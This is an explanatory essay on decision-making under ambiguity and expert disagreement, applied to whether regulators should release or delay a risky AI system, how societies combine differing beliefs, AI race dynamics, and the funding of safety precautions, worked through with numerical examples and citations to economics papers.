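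Release would be worth 56.7 units of utility to the regulator if the chance of catastrophe were a known 8.7%. Ambiguity aversion lowers that value to 47.9, so the ambiguity premium is 8.8.

| *a* | Value of release | Ambiguity premium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (φ is a straight line) | 56.7 | 0 | Release |
| 0.005 | 52.3 | 4.3 | Release |
| 0.01 | 47.9 | 8.8 | Delay |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 45.7 | Delay |
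| 1 | 1.1 | 55.6 | Delay |
| Maxmin rule | 0 | 56.7 | Delay |

The better choice switches to delaying the AI system when *a* rises above about 0.0076. This threshold depends on the scale of the utilities, so an example helps to interpret it. Suppose an option is worth 100 if one expert is right and 0 if another is, and both are equally credible. Someone with *a* = 0.005 would accept a sure 44 in its place, and someone with *a* = 0.01 would accept a sure 38. A regulator who would accept less than about 41 should delay the system.

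As *a* grows, the value of release falls towards its worst case, which is zero. The term for the 20% forecast, exp(0), stays at 1 while the other two shrink towards zero, so release is worth about ln(3)/*a* when *a* is large. Klibanoff and colleagues proved more generally that extreme concavity leads to the maxmin rule, applied to all the priors with positive weight.

The premium depends on the forecasts as well as on the regulator. Suppose new research changes the forecasts to 5%, 8% and 13%, which still average 8.7%. With *a* = 0.01, release is now worth 55.3 and the regulator allows it, although the regulator's attitude hasn't changed. An expected-utility maximizer would value release the same under the old and new forecasts. A maxmin regulator would still delay, because release is worth only 35 if the chance of catastrophe is 13%.

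Weighting the forecasts also limits the influence of a single outlier, but an extreme one can still change the decision. If 99 forecasters say 1% and one says 20%, with equal weight, release is worth 93.4 to the regulator with *a* = 0.01, instead of 0 under the maxmin rule. But if the outlier is Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, φ magnifies the huge loss expected under that forecast, and the overall value falls to about 7, although the plain average is 90. At this *a*, one such forecaster in about 250 is enough to make the regulator delay.

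With an exponential φ, adding the same sure gain to every option never changes the choice. With a logarithmic φ, people become less cautious as they become better off. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, a person prefers an 18% chance of winning 1 to a chance that is either 10% or 30%, but the preference reverses if they could also win 100 on an unrelated event. A regulator who expects a prosperous future without the new AI system could therefore be more willing to gamble on the system than one who doesn't.

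### Adjusted probabilities and the value of precautions

A regulator who follows this model values small changes as if the more pessimistic forecasts were likelier than the regulator believes. Heal and Lucchetta (2026), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, analyse this effect for investors. They multiply each prior's weight by the slope of φ at the expected utility under that prior, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Since a concave φ is steepest where expected utility is low, the more pessimistic priors gain weight. They prove that weight shifts this way for any concave φ, whatever the original weights.

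With *a* = 0.01, the slopes for the three forecasts are in the ratio 0.387 : 0.472 : 1. The equal weights therefore become about 0.21, 0.25 and 0.54, and the average probability of catastrophe rises from 8.7% to about 12.2%.

Suppose the release is going ahead, and the regulator can require an emergency fund that costs 1 in every case and recovers 10 in a catastrophe. At 8.7% the fund is worth 0.87, less than it costs. At 12.2% it is worth 1.22, so the regulator requires it. An observer who saw only this decision might conclude that the regulator thought the risk was higher than the average forecaster did.

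The adjusted probability gives the wrong answer if the regulator applies it to the release as a whole. With *a* = 0.005, it is 10.4%, above the 10% at which release and delay break even, so an expected-utility maximizer who believed it would delay. Yet this regulator allows the release, which is worth 52.3 to them. The adjusted weights describe how much someone already exposed to the whole disagreement values a small change in that exposure.

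The same distinction matters for Heal and Lucchetta's "cost of uncertainty", the difference between an asset's expected value under the original weights and under the adjusted ones. When *a* is 0.01, this difference is 17.8 for release, about twice the premium of 8.8. The difference is the right discount for an investor adding a small stake, but it overstates what the regulator would give up to remove all the ambiguity.

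Heal and Lucchetta also argue that convex payoffs, such as stakes in startups that pay enormously in the best cases, cushion investors against ambiguity. Their simulation only weakly supports this. Ambiguity aversion reduced the value of the convex asset by 40% and that of the linear asset by 31%. The convex asset lost less in absolute terms, but it was worth less to begin with.

### Penalty models: doubting a forecast at a price

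Another family of models came from control engineering, where engineers design machines to work even when their model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics. Their decision maker has one reference set of probabilities and also prepares for more pessimistic ones, which count less the further they are from the reference.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put this in a general form. The value of option f is

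V(f) = the minimum of E_p[u(f)] + c(p) over all priors p,

where c(p) is a penalty for using the prior p. If the penalty is zero inside some set of priors and infinite outside it, this is the maxmin rule. In Hansen and Sargent's version, the penalty is a price, θ, multiplied by the relative entropy between p and the reference, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are the same and grows as they diverge.

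The AI regulator can apply the same penalty to the weights on the forecasts. They start from equal weights and imagine an opponent who shifts the weights to make release look bad, and who must pay for every shift. The relative entropy of new weights *w* from the original weights μ is the sum of *w* × ln(*w*/μ) over the forecasts. With θ = 100, the opponent's options include these:

| Weights on 1%, 5%, 20% | Expected value of release | Penalty | Total |
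|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 56.7 | 0 | 56.7 |
| 0.21, 0.25, 0.54 | 38.8 | 9.0 | 47.9 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 109.9 | 109.9 |

The lowest total is 47.9, which equals the value of release in the smooth model with *a* = 0.01, and the opponent's best weights are the adjusted weights from before. Both matches hold whenever φ is exponential and θ = 1/*a*.

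To see why, let *x* be the expected utility under a forecast, *v* the value of release in the smooth model, and *w\** the adjusted weight on that forecast. The definitions of *v* and *w\** imply that *x* = *v* − θ × ln(*w\**/μ) for each forecast. Averaging *x* across forecasts with any weights *w* and adding the penalty gives *v* plus θ times the relative entropy of *w* from *w\**. This relative entropy is zero when *w* equals *w\** and positive otherwise, so the minimum over *w* is *v*. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) formally proves this identity, which came from probability theory.

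So far the regulator has doubted only how much weight to give each forecast. They may also doubt every forecast, because all the forecasters could be missing the same thing. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) separates these two worries, and Hashidate studies people who have both and weigh each separately.

The second worry has a far larger effect in this example, because the values of success and catastrophe differ by 500 units, while the forecasts' values for release differ by at most 95. If the regulator sets the penalty for both kinds of doubt at 100, release is worth −162. Even if both penalties are 1,000, which implies much less doubt, release is worth 45.3 and the regulator delays.

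Hashidate also proves that only the average forecast matters when the penalty for doubting the forecasts equals the penalty for doubting the weights. A regulator with equal penalties is just as cautious when every forecaster says 8.7% as when they say 1%, 5% and 20%. If a government becomes more cautious when experts start to disagree but their average stays the same, its penalty for doubting the weights must be lower than its penalty for doubting the forecasts. A government that doesn't respond to disagreement may still distrust the experts.

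### Epstein's objection

Klibanoff and colleagues claimed that their model has the advantage of separating beliefs from attitudes. If φ describes the person rather than the particular decision, economists can estimate it from bets on urns and apply it to other decisions. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argued that this transfer is unjustified.

His example has two urns. The first holds 90 balls, 30 labelled *r* and 60 labelled *b* or *g* in unknown proportion. One draw from it determines the contents of the second urn, which holds three balls:

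- one red, one blue and one green if the draw is *r*;
- one red and two blue if it is *b*;
- one red and two green if it is *g*.

People then bet on the colour of a ball from the second urn. In another version, they also learn that the first urn holds at least 20 *b* balls and at least 20 *g* balls. The bet on blue is now less ambiguous, so people should value it more. But by symmetry, each of the three possible contents of the second urn has a weight of one third in both versions, so the model can explain the change only if the same person's φ differs between them.

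Epstein also objected to the model's assumption that people obey expected utility when they bet on which prior is right. In his example, this assumption implies that people are untroubled by the unknown mix in the first urn but averse to the ambiguity it creates in the second.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had left out part of what people know. They used a first urn of six balls, two labelled *r*, and gave weights to its five possible mixes. Depending on the mix, the chance of drawing blue from the second urn is 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 4/9 or 5/9. Learning that the first urn holds at least one *b* and one *g* rules out the two extremes. If the weights are symmetrical, the average stays at 1/3 but the spread narrows, so an ambiguity-averse person values the bet more even though φ is unchanged.

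Epstein had anticipated this answer, arguing that if theorists can always add another layer of uncertainty, no behaviour could refute the assumption about bets on priors. Klibanoff and colleagues replied that experimenters can test the assumption whenever the first urn physically exists, and that what people know determines the layers of uncertainty.

The reply works for urns but shows how much information the AI calculation left out. The regulator might give the three forecasts equal weight because good evidence shows that each is equally likely to be right, or because they know nothing about the forecasters. In the first case, the chance of catastrophe is a known 8.7%, and release should be worth 56.7. In the second, it is worth 47.9 if *a* is 0.01. Anyone who applies the model has to decide how well the evidence supports the weights, which they cannot learn from bets on urns.

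Epstein's second example shows how the smooth model and maxmin differ. Two administrators who have no contact with each other each fill an urn with red and blue balls. A person can bet on red from either urn or toss a coin to choose the urn. Under maxmin, the toss is worth no more than betting on one urn, because both urns could have their worst mix at once. Under the smooth model it is worth more, because two bad mixes are less likely than one. Similarly, if the payoff is proportional to the money spent, an official funding two unrelated methods of making AI safe would gain from splitting the budget under the smooth model but not under maxmin.

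### Finding the weights for AI

The smooth model requires its user to put weights on the forecasts, while maxmin needs only the list of forecasts. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest treating the weights as beliefs about which expert is the best informed. In principle, a regulator could reveal those beliefs by betting on the experts. The bets would need an event that shows which expert was right, and an AI catastrophe is a poor choice because few people would survive to settle them.

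*Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) provides a different foundation, in which the priors form a statistical model and the person believes that enough data would reveal the true one. This suits ordinary AI accidents, which regulators can count to estimate a rate. But a single release that either ends in catastrophe or doesn't can never show whether the probability of catastrophe was 5% or 20%.

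Nearer events can still shift the weights if the forecasters also make predictions about them. Suppose the forecasters who put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 20% also put the chance of a serious AI accident this year at 10%, 20% and 50%. If the year passes without one, Bayes' rule gives new weights by multiplying their equal weights by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and rescaling to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. With *a* = 0.01, release is now worth 58.5, and the regulator allows it.

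The outcomes of nearer events may not show which forecasters are more reliable. AI experts and superforecasters have been about equally accurate so far, so a regulator has little reason to favour either group's estimate of extinction risk.

Weighting each forecast by the number of experts who hold it would be simple, but it rewards whichever side recruits more forecasters, and experts who share the same sources are not independent. The regulator could also use their own judgement, but then small differences in the weights can decide the outcome. If the 1% and 5% forecasts share the remaining weight equally, the regulator with *a* = 0.01 delays when the 20% forecast has a weight above 31%, while an expected-utility maximizer delays only above 41%. The first regulator would delay if the 20% forecast had a weight of a third, but allow the release if it had 30%.

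## Turning many people's beliefs into one collective choice

The discussion so far has assumed a single regulator who decides using experts' forecasts. But parliaments make AI laws, and their members and voters disagree about the odds and want different things. The rule that combines their views can make a society ambiguity-averse even if none of its members is. *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) assumes that each individual has one prior and maximizes expected utility. Because these priors differ, society has a set of priors, to which it applies the maxmin rule.

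Whether a society should choose in this way depends partly on how far it must respect what its members agree on.

### When everyone agrees on the odds

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, studied choices between lotteries with known probabilities. He assumed that each individual and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society must find one option at least as good as another if everyone in it does (the Pareto principle). He proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, though the theorem does not determine the weights.

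Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation, but the economist Amartya Sen disagreed, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. One difficulty is that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and these utilities may not measure how well off people are.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, stress that Harsanyi's theorem is also limited to cases where everyone uses the same probabilities, as they would at a roulette table but not at a horse race. In those cases, a planner can respect people's expectations before the event as well as their welfare after it, but these aims can conflict when probabilities differ.

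### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose a country can deploy a powerful AI system quickly or delay it. In state A, a few companies keep control of the technology and profit at the expense of everyone else. In state B, the technology becomes cheap and widely available, and the companies lose what they invested. Delay is worth 0 to everyone.

| | Payoff in state A | Payoff in state B | Own probability of A | Own expected payoff |
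|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 9 | −11 | 80% | 5 |
| Public | −11 | 9 | 20% | 5 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | | |

The developers expect a payoff of 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5, and the public expects the same because it puts 80% on the opposite state. Both groups vote for fast deployment, yet their combined payoff is −2 in either state. No single probability would justify both votes, because the developers gain on average only if the probability of A is above 55%, and the public only if it is below 45%.

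*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country that can build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect foreign business to sweep away their old way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to that way of life. Mongin argues that a planner should consider people's reasons as well as their preferences. He concludes that the planner has no obligation either to build the bridge or to refuse it, because these reasons conflict.

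The argument against deploying the AI system is stronger, because the total is negative in both states. But this depends on the planner giving the two groups roughly equal weight. If the developers' payoffs get more than 55% of the weight, deployment is a gain in state A.

The same disagreement also prevents Harsanyi's theorem from carrying over. Suppose a side bet affects only the developers, who gain 1 in state A and lose 3 in state B. They expect to gain 0.2 and the public is indifferent, so under the Pareto principle society must approve the bet. If society gives the developers any weight, it must put the probability of A at 75% or more. A mirror-image bet that affects only the public requires society to put it at 25% or less. Society can satisfy both requirements only by giving one of the groups no weight.

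Mongin proved a general version in 1995. He assumed that the individuals and the planner all obey Savage's axioms and, roughly, that the individuals have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. If the planner respects every unanimous strict preference, the planner's probabilities or utilities must match one individual's. If the planner must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with those who share a preference when everyone else is indifferent, no such planner can exist.

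Most theorists respond by weakening the Pareto principle and keeping the planner rational in Savage's sense. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should respect unanimous preferences only between options whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. This implies that society's prior is a weighted average of the individuals' priors. In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), Brandl added further conditions, including equal treatment of everyone, and showed that the weights must then be equal.

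Averaging can also miss information that people's answers reveal only when combined. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 5 of 100 balls are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and a planner asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Anyone who has drawn a white ball says 5%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 5%, the planner can work out that both drew white, so the probability is 100%, but the average of their answers is still 5%. Engineers at two AI companies could be in this position if each had seen a rare warning sign and assumed that the other company's system was fine.

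### When people hold sets of priors

In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) allowed each person to have a set of priors. A person firmly prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior in their set, just as the earlier regulator required all the forecasts to agree. Society has the same kind of preferences, and the Pareto principle applies only to firm preferences.

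Their first theorem assumes a finite number of people and possible states, and outcomes that can be mixed like lotteries. It also assumes that tastes differ enough that, for each person, there are two certain outcomes where that person strictly prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Society then respects the Pareto principle if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The second is that every prior in society's set is also in the set of each person with a positive weight.

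In their example, the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy at 10–50%, and the British government puts it at 40–60%. The European Commission may use only probabilities that fall in both ranges, which are those from 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10–30%, the ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to ignore one of the governments. Someone with a single prior either imposes it on society or has no weight.

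Their second theorem applies the Pareto principle only to choices where everyone values the possible outcomes alike. It needs a weaker assumption about tastes, that everyone ranks some pair of guaranteed outcomes in the same strict order. Society's utility is again a weighted sum, but its set of priors can now contain any weighted average of priors from the individuals' sets. In the example, the Commission could use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, even if the French range were 10–30%.

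These theorems restrict society's beliefs but not how cautious it is. Danan and colleagues show that if society turns its firm preferences into a complete and reasonably consistent ranking, it must weigh each option's lowest expected utility against its highest. Maxmin is the most cautious way to do this. A society can therefore be more or less ambiguity-averse than its members.

The impossibility would return if society also had to respect its members' ambiguity aversion, even if they all had the same set of priors. Suppose the developers and the public both consider every probability of state A from 20% to 80% plausible. Under the maxmin rule, each group values deployment at −7, so each would rather accept a certain loss of 5. The Pareto principle would then require society to choose the certain losses, which total 10, although the two groups' combined loss from deployment would be only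 2 in either state. The ambiguity is about which group will lose, so it disappears when a planner adds up the payoffs.

### Respecting people who reserve judgement

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, studied a principle they call Pareto\*. Under this principle, if nobody finds one policy at least as good as another, whether because they prefer the other or because they cannot compare the two, society should not find it at least as good either.

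This principle also causes trouble in the AI example. With probabilities from 20% to 80%, each group's expected payoff from deployment ranges from −7 to 5, so neither group can say that delay is at least as good. Under Pareto\*, society cannot say so either. But if the groups have equal weight, society loses 2 from deployment in both states, so delay is better. The agreement is spurious again, because the developers are thinking of a probability of 80% and the public is thinking of 20%.

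Kurata and Nakamura's first theorem makes the same assumptions as the first theorem of Danan and colleagues, including diverse tastes. Under these assumptions, Pareto\* holds only if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and one of two conditions is met. Either everyone with a positive weight has the same single prior, and society's set of priors contains it, or only one person has a positive weight, and society's set contains all of that person's priors. Pareto\* therefore requires a dictator even when everyone has the same set of priors, if that set contains more than one.

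Their second theorem applies Pareto\* only to choices where tastes agree, and assumes only that everyone ranks some pair of certain outcomes in the same strict order. Then, whichever prior we pick from each person's set, society's set must contain some weighted average of those priors. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, proved a parallel result for people who know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes.

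If society respects both principles when tastes agree, a planner has more freedom when people hold conflicting precise beliefs than when they share the same imprecise one. Suppose everyone thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 19%. Society's set of probabilities must then be exactly that range, so the planner cannot replace it with 10%. If instead half the people say 1% and half say 19%, society's set can be any range between those figures, or just 10%.

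Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considered people who find some priors more plausible than others. As in the penalty models, each prior *p* has a penalty c(*p*), which is zero for the priors that the person finds most plausible. Someone finds option f at least as good as option g if, under every prior,

E_p[u(f)] + c(*p*) ≥ E_p[u(g)].

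Nakamura assumed finitely many states, outcomes in a finite-dimensional space, unbounded utilities and diverse tastes. If individuals and society all have preferences of this form and society respects the ordinary Pareto principle, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Society's penalty for each prior must be at least each person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight.

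Society must give at least one prior a penalty of zero, and so must everyone with a positive weight, which means they must all agree that this prior is among the most plausible. If one person finds 5% the most plausible chance of catastrophe and another finds 6%, society has to give one person no weight, even if both take every figure from 1% to 20% seriously.

The theorem gives only a necessary condition, and Nakamura describes an example in which society meets it but still violates the Pareto principle. The ordinary principle also covers cases of spurious agreement, so the result may be a better reason to weaken the principle than to give up on combining beliefs. Nakamura leaves open whether a reasonable weaker principle would avoid the problem.

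### A public split over AI

Suppose a planner has to choose on behalf of both developers, who are certain that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and the public, which considers any chance from 1% to 20% possible. Both groups value the outcomes as the regulator did, with 100 for a successful release, −400 for a catastrophe and 50 for delay.

| Planner's rule | Probabilities used | Value of release | Choice |
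|---|---|---|---|
| Use only what both groups accept | 1% | 95 | Release |
| Average the 1% with the middle of the public's range | 5.75% | 71.25 | Release |
| Pool all the priors and apply maxmin | 1–20% | 0 | Delay |

If the planner uses only the priors that all groups share, the more certain group decides, which rewards people for overstating their certainty. In *Robust Social Planning*, which opens with experts' disagreement over AI, Mudekereza (2025) also recommends giving more weight to people with smaller sets of priors, out of respect for their confidence. That may suit experts with good evidence, but AI developers can sound confident because they have a product to sell.

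Under pooled maxmin, the most pessimistic credible group decides, so whoever judges which groups are credible has as much power as whoever lists the regulator's forecasts. Pessimism can also favour release. If a third group thinks delay carries a 30% chance that a careless rival will cause the same catastrophe, the worst-case value of delay is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 400 = −85, and the planner releases the system.

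Averaging gives every group some influence but removes the ambiguity. A planner who averages would release the system whether the public was evenly split between risk estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% or unanimously put the risk at 8.7%. In the divided public, though, nobody believes the 8.7% figure, and a third of people think release is worth nothing.

Mudekereza's planner refuses to average for another reason. It worries that everyone's model may be wrong, and it regards a mixture of models as a statistical artefact with less support than its parts. When people value the outcomes alike, the planner adopts the one individual's belief that gives the highest welfare. This seems an unwise way to choose a forecast of AI risk, since optimistic forecasts tend to make welfare look higher.

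The smooth model is a compromise. If a planner weights each forecast by the share of the public that believes it and sets *a* to 0.01, they would release the system for the unanimous public but delay it for the divided one. But this weighting treats popular beliefs as more likely to be true, and none of the theorems determines how large *a* should be. Experiments can measure how cautious real groups are, but a government would still have to decide whether to be equally cautious on their behalf.

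## What the models recommend for the pace of AI

In most of the examples so far, the regulator had a safe choice, because delay was worth 50 whatever happened. Greater aversion to ambiguity therefore favoured delay. This can reverse when delay could also turn out badly.

Suppose that during a delay a careless rival releases its own system with probability *q*, which makes the delay worth −100 instead of 50. The expected value of delay is then 50(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 50 − 150*q*. If forecasts of *q* run from 0 to 0.5, the worst case for delay is −25. The worst case for release is still 0, under the forecast of a 20% chance of catastrophe, so a maxmin regulator allows the release. The regulator switches from delay to release when the highest forecast of *q* passes 1/3.

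Ambiguity aversion alone can cause such a release. A regulator who averages the forecasts and gives the 20% forecast half the weight values release at 42.5. If their average estimate of *q* is 4%, they value delay at 44 and choose it. A maxmin regulator who has heard the same forecasts, including one that puts *q* at 0.5, releases the system. The smooth-model regulator with *a* = 0.01, who valued release at 47.9 and delay at 50, switches to release if they give a weight of only about 2% to the forecast that *q* is 0.5 and the rest to a forecast of 0.

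This restores some power to the company. An opponent could block the release with one credible forecast that puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but the company can now undo the block with one credible forecast that puts *q* above 1/3.

The company's argument also works only if release stops the rival. If the rival is equally likely to go ahead whether or not the company releases, and its system does the same damage, release is worth −100*q* under the 20% forecast, or −50 when *q* is 0.5.

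| Situation | Worst case for release | Worst case for delay | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0 | 50 | Delay |
| *q* up to 0.2, release stops the rival | 0 | 20 | Delay |
| *q* up to 0.5, release stops the rival | 0 | −25 | Release |
| *q* up to 0.5, rival goes ahead anyway | −50 | −25 | Delay |

"If we don't, they will" is a reason to hurry only if hurrying stops them.

### When each rival fears the worst of the other

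Now suppose two countries are both in the regulator's position, and each judges the technology by the 20% forecast. Each country's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other country delays | Other country releases |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 50 | −100 |
| Release | 0 | 0 |

If each country is sure that the other will wait, both wait and get 50, and if each is sure that the other will release, both release and get 0. Neither country wants to race, but either will release if it cannot rule out a probability above 1/3 that the other will. Suspicion also reinforces itself, because a country that knows its rival reasons this way has more cause to expect the rival to release.

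Two countries that averaged the forecasts of catastrophe could not sustain a stable pause, because release would be worth 56.7 to each of them even if the other waited. Ambiguity aversion towards the technology makes a stable pause possible, but it can still break down if the countries are also ambiguity averse towards each other. Inspections that convinced each side that *q* was below 1/3 would preserve the pause without changing either country's view of the technology.

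*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game between two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the cost of losing control can exceed the value of winning. If both states consider that cost low, they race, especially when they are nearly level. If they consider it very high, both pause. In some cases between these, as in the table above, both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it. In other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

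Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger does not slow a race. A catastrophe would ruin the loser as well as the winner, so each player counts the same harm whether it deploys or waits, and the harm cancels out of the decision. Players then deploy even when the expected outcome is negative for them, and they do so under a wider range of conditions as the size of the catastrophe grows. Tan proposes holding the player who deploys liable and having players agree to share the winner's prize.

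The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the opponent will keep accelerating, which amounts to setting *q* close to 1. Under that assumption, waiting does not improve safety. In Roussel and colleagues' game, pausing can still be the best response to a pause, so the size of the catastrophe matters.

Rivals can also restrain themselves without trusting each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes likelier as the leading system gets further ahead of safety. The firms race when the danger is low, but keep pace with safety when it is high, because a firm that raced ahead would then probably lose its profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either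 racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

Everyone in that model knows the danger exactly, so AI companies can slow down or speed up without being ambiguity-averse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that firms race when the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

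Ambiguity aversion can also reduce the incentive to race. Hellmann and Thijssen show this in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?* for two firms that follow the maxmin rule and choose when to enter a market whose growth rate is ambiguous. For a firm that waits for the other to enter first, the worst case is slow growth. Slow growth also hurts the firm that enters first, but fast growth would bring in its competitor sooner and end its monopoly. If the monopoly is valuable enough, fast growth becomes the first firm's worst case once the market is large. Entering first is then worth less than it would be to a firm that simply expected slow growth, so there is less reason to rush.

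An AI company that feared both weak demand and quick imitation might hold back in the same way, but these firms can lose only money. A country that expects its rival's victory to be ruinous has much more to fear from going second.

### Which precautions ambiguity aversion favours

Governments and donors can also spend money on making AI safer while development continues. Ambiguity aversion encourages this spending if it helps most under the worst forecasts, since it then narrows the gap between the outcomes expected under good and bad forecasts, and discourages it if the money would be wasted under the worst forecasts, since that widens the gap.

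A simple model based on an idea from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen shows both effects. An altruist can fund either projects that help people now, which are worth 1, or work that might prevent an existential catastrophe. Humanity's survival is worth 100.

Suppose the altruist knows that the prevention work would succeed, but not whether it is needed. Funding it guarantees 100, while funding the other projects yields 101 if humanity would have survived anyway and 1 if it would not. Prevention therefore has the better worst case. Now suppose that catastrophe is certain without the work, but nobody knows whether the work would succeed. The other projects guarantee 1, while prevention yields 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the other projects have the better worst case.

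The alpha-maxmin rule gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case the rest, so a higher α means more pessimism. If the work is sure to succeed but the altruist knows nothing about the odds that it is needed, the other projects are worth 101 − 100α, and prevention wins when α exceeds 0.01. If the work is sure to be needed but the odds of success are unknown, prevention is worth 100 − 100α and loses only when α exceeds 0.99. Ambiguity alone is therefore a poor reason to give up on prevention when the stakes are this high, but it becomes a good reason if success is very unlikely. If the chance of success lies between 0 and 2%, prevention is worth 2 − 2α and loses whenever α exceeds 0.5.

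People may be unsure both whether AI is dangerous and whether safety work would help. Suppose an optimistic forecast gives a 5% chance that safety work would make the difference between survival and catastrophe, and a 95% chance that humanity would survive either way. A pessimistic forecast gives a 50% chance of catastrophe whatever anyone does, and only a 0.5% chance that the work would make the difference.

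| Forecast | Prevention | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100 | 96 |
| Pessimistic | 50 | 50.5 |
| Average | 75 | 73.25 |

An altruist who averages the forecasts funds prevention, while one who follows the maxmin rule funds the other projects. Fatalism about AI can therefore discourage ambiguity-averse donors from funding safety work, even if they think a catastrophe is quite likely.

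Economists have found a related split in the demand for insurance and protection. Insurance pays out after a loss, self-insurance limits the damage, as a sprinkler does in a fire, and self-protection makes the loss less likely. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, used the smooth model to show that ambiguity aversion raises demand for insurance and self-insurance but may lower demand for self-protection.

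Suppose someone has a wealth of 100 if things go well and 25 after a loss, and their utility is the square root of their wealth. The average forecast of the chance of a loss is 8.7%. Because they are averse to ambiguity, they value small changes as if the chance were 12.2%, as the regulator did.

| Small precaution | Most they would pay at 8.7% | Most they would pay at 12.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of wealth after a loss | 0.16 | 0.22 |
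| One percentage point off the chance of a loss | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The extra unit is worth more at 12.2% because the person is likelier to need it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point brings the same benefit at either risk level, since the difference between having 100 and having 25 doesn't change. But the person pays for the cut even if the loss happens, when money is scarcest, so they would pay slightly less for it when a loss seems likelier.

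This result assumes that the precaution takes the same number of percentage points off every forecast. The economist Arthur Snow showed in 2011 that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection if the precaution cuts every forecast by the same proportion. For the AI regulator, whose payoffs are already in utility, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 0.5 under the 1% forecast, 2.5 under the 5% forecast and 10 under the 20% forecast. The plain average is 4.3, and the average with the adjusted weights is 6.1. Berger's *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* shows that ambiguity aversion also raises self-protection if people make the effort one period before the danger and the effort does not add to the ambiguity.

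AI safety research is done well before the danger arises, as Berger assumes, but its effect is uncertain. If it works about equally well however dangerous AI turns out to be, ambiguity-averse governments should fund more of it. If it works only on systems that were never very dangerous, they should spend more on limiting the damage, for example on backup systems.

### The case for precaution, premise by premise

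Many advocates of AI regulation skip forecasts altogether and compare the worst outcomes. This older rule, called maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used it in his theory of justice and said that it makes most sense under three conditions:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the person choosing cares little for anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
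- the other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that policymakers should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, the second option seems wiser. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that people need not guard against every disaster they can imagine.

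Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies the argument to AI in reply to the two Princeton researchers who think extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson argues that when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, without waiting for precise figures. Extinction clearly meets Rawls's third condition, so the argument depends on whether the other two hold.

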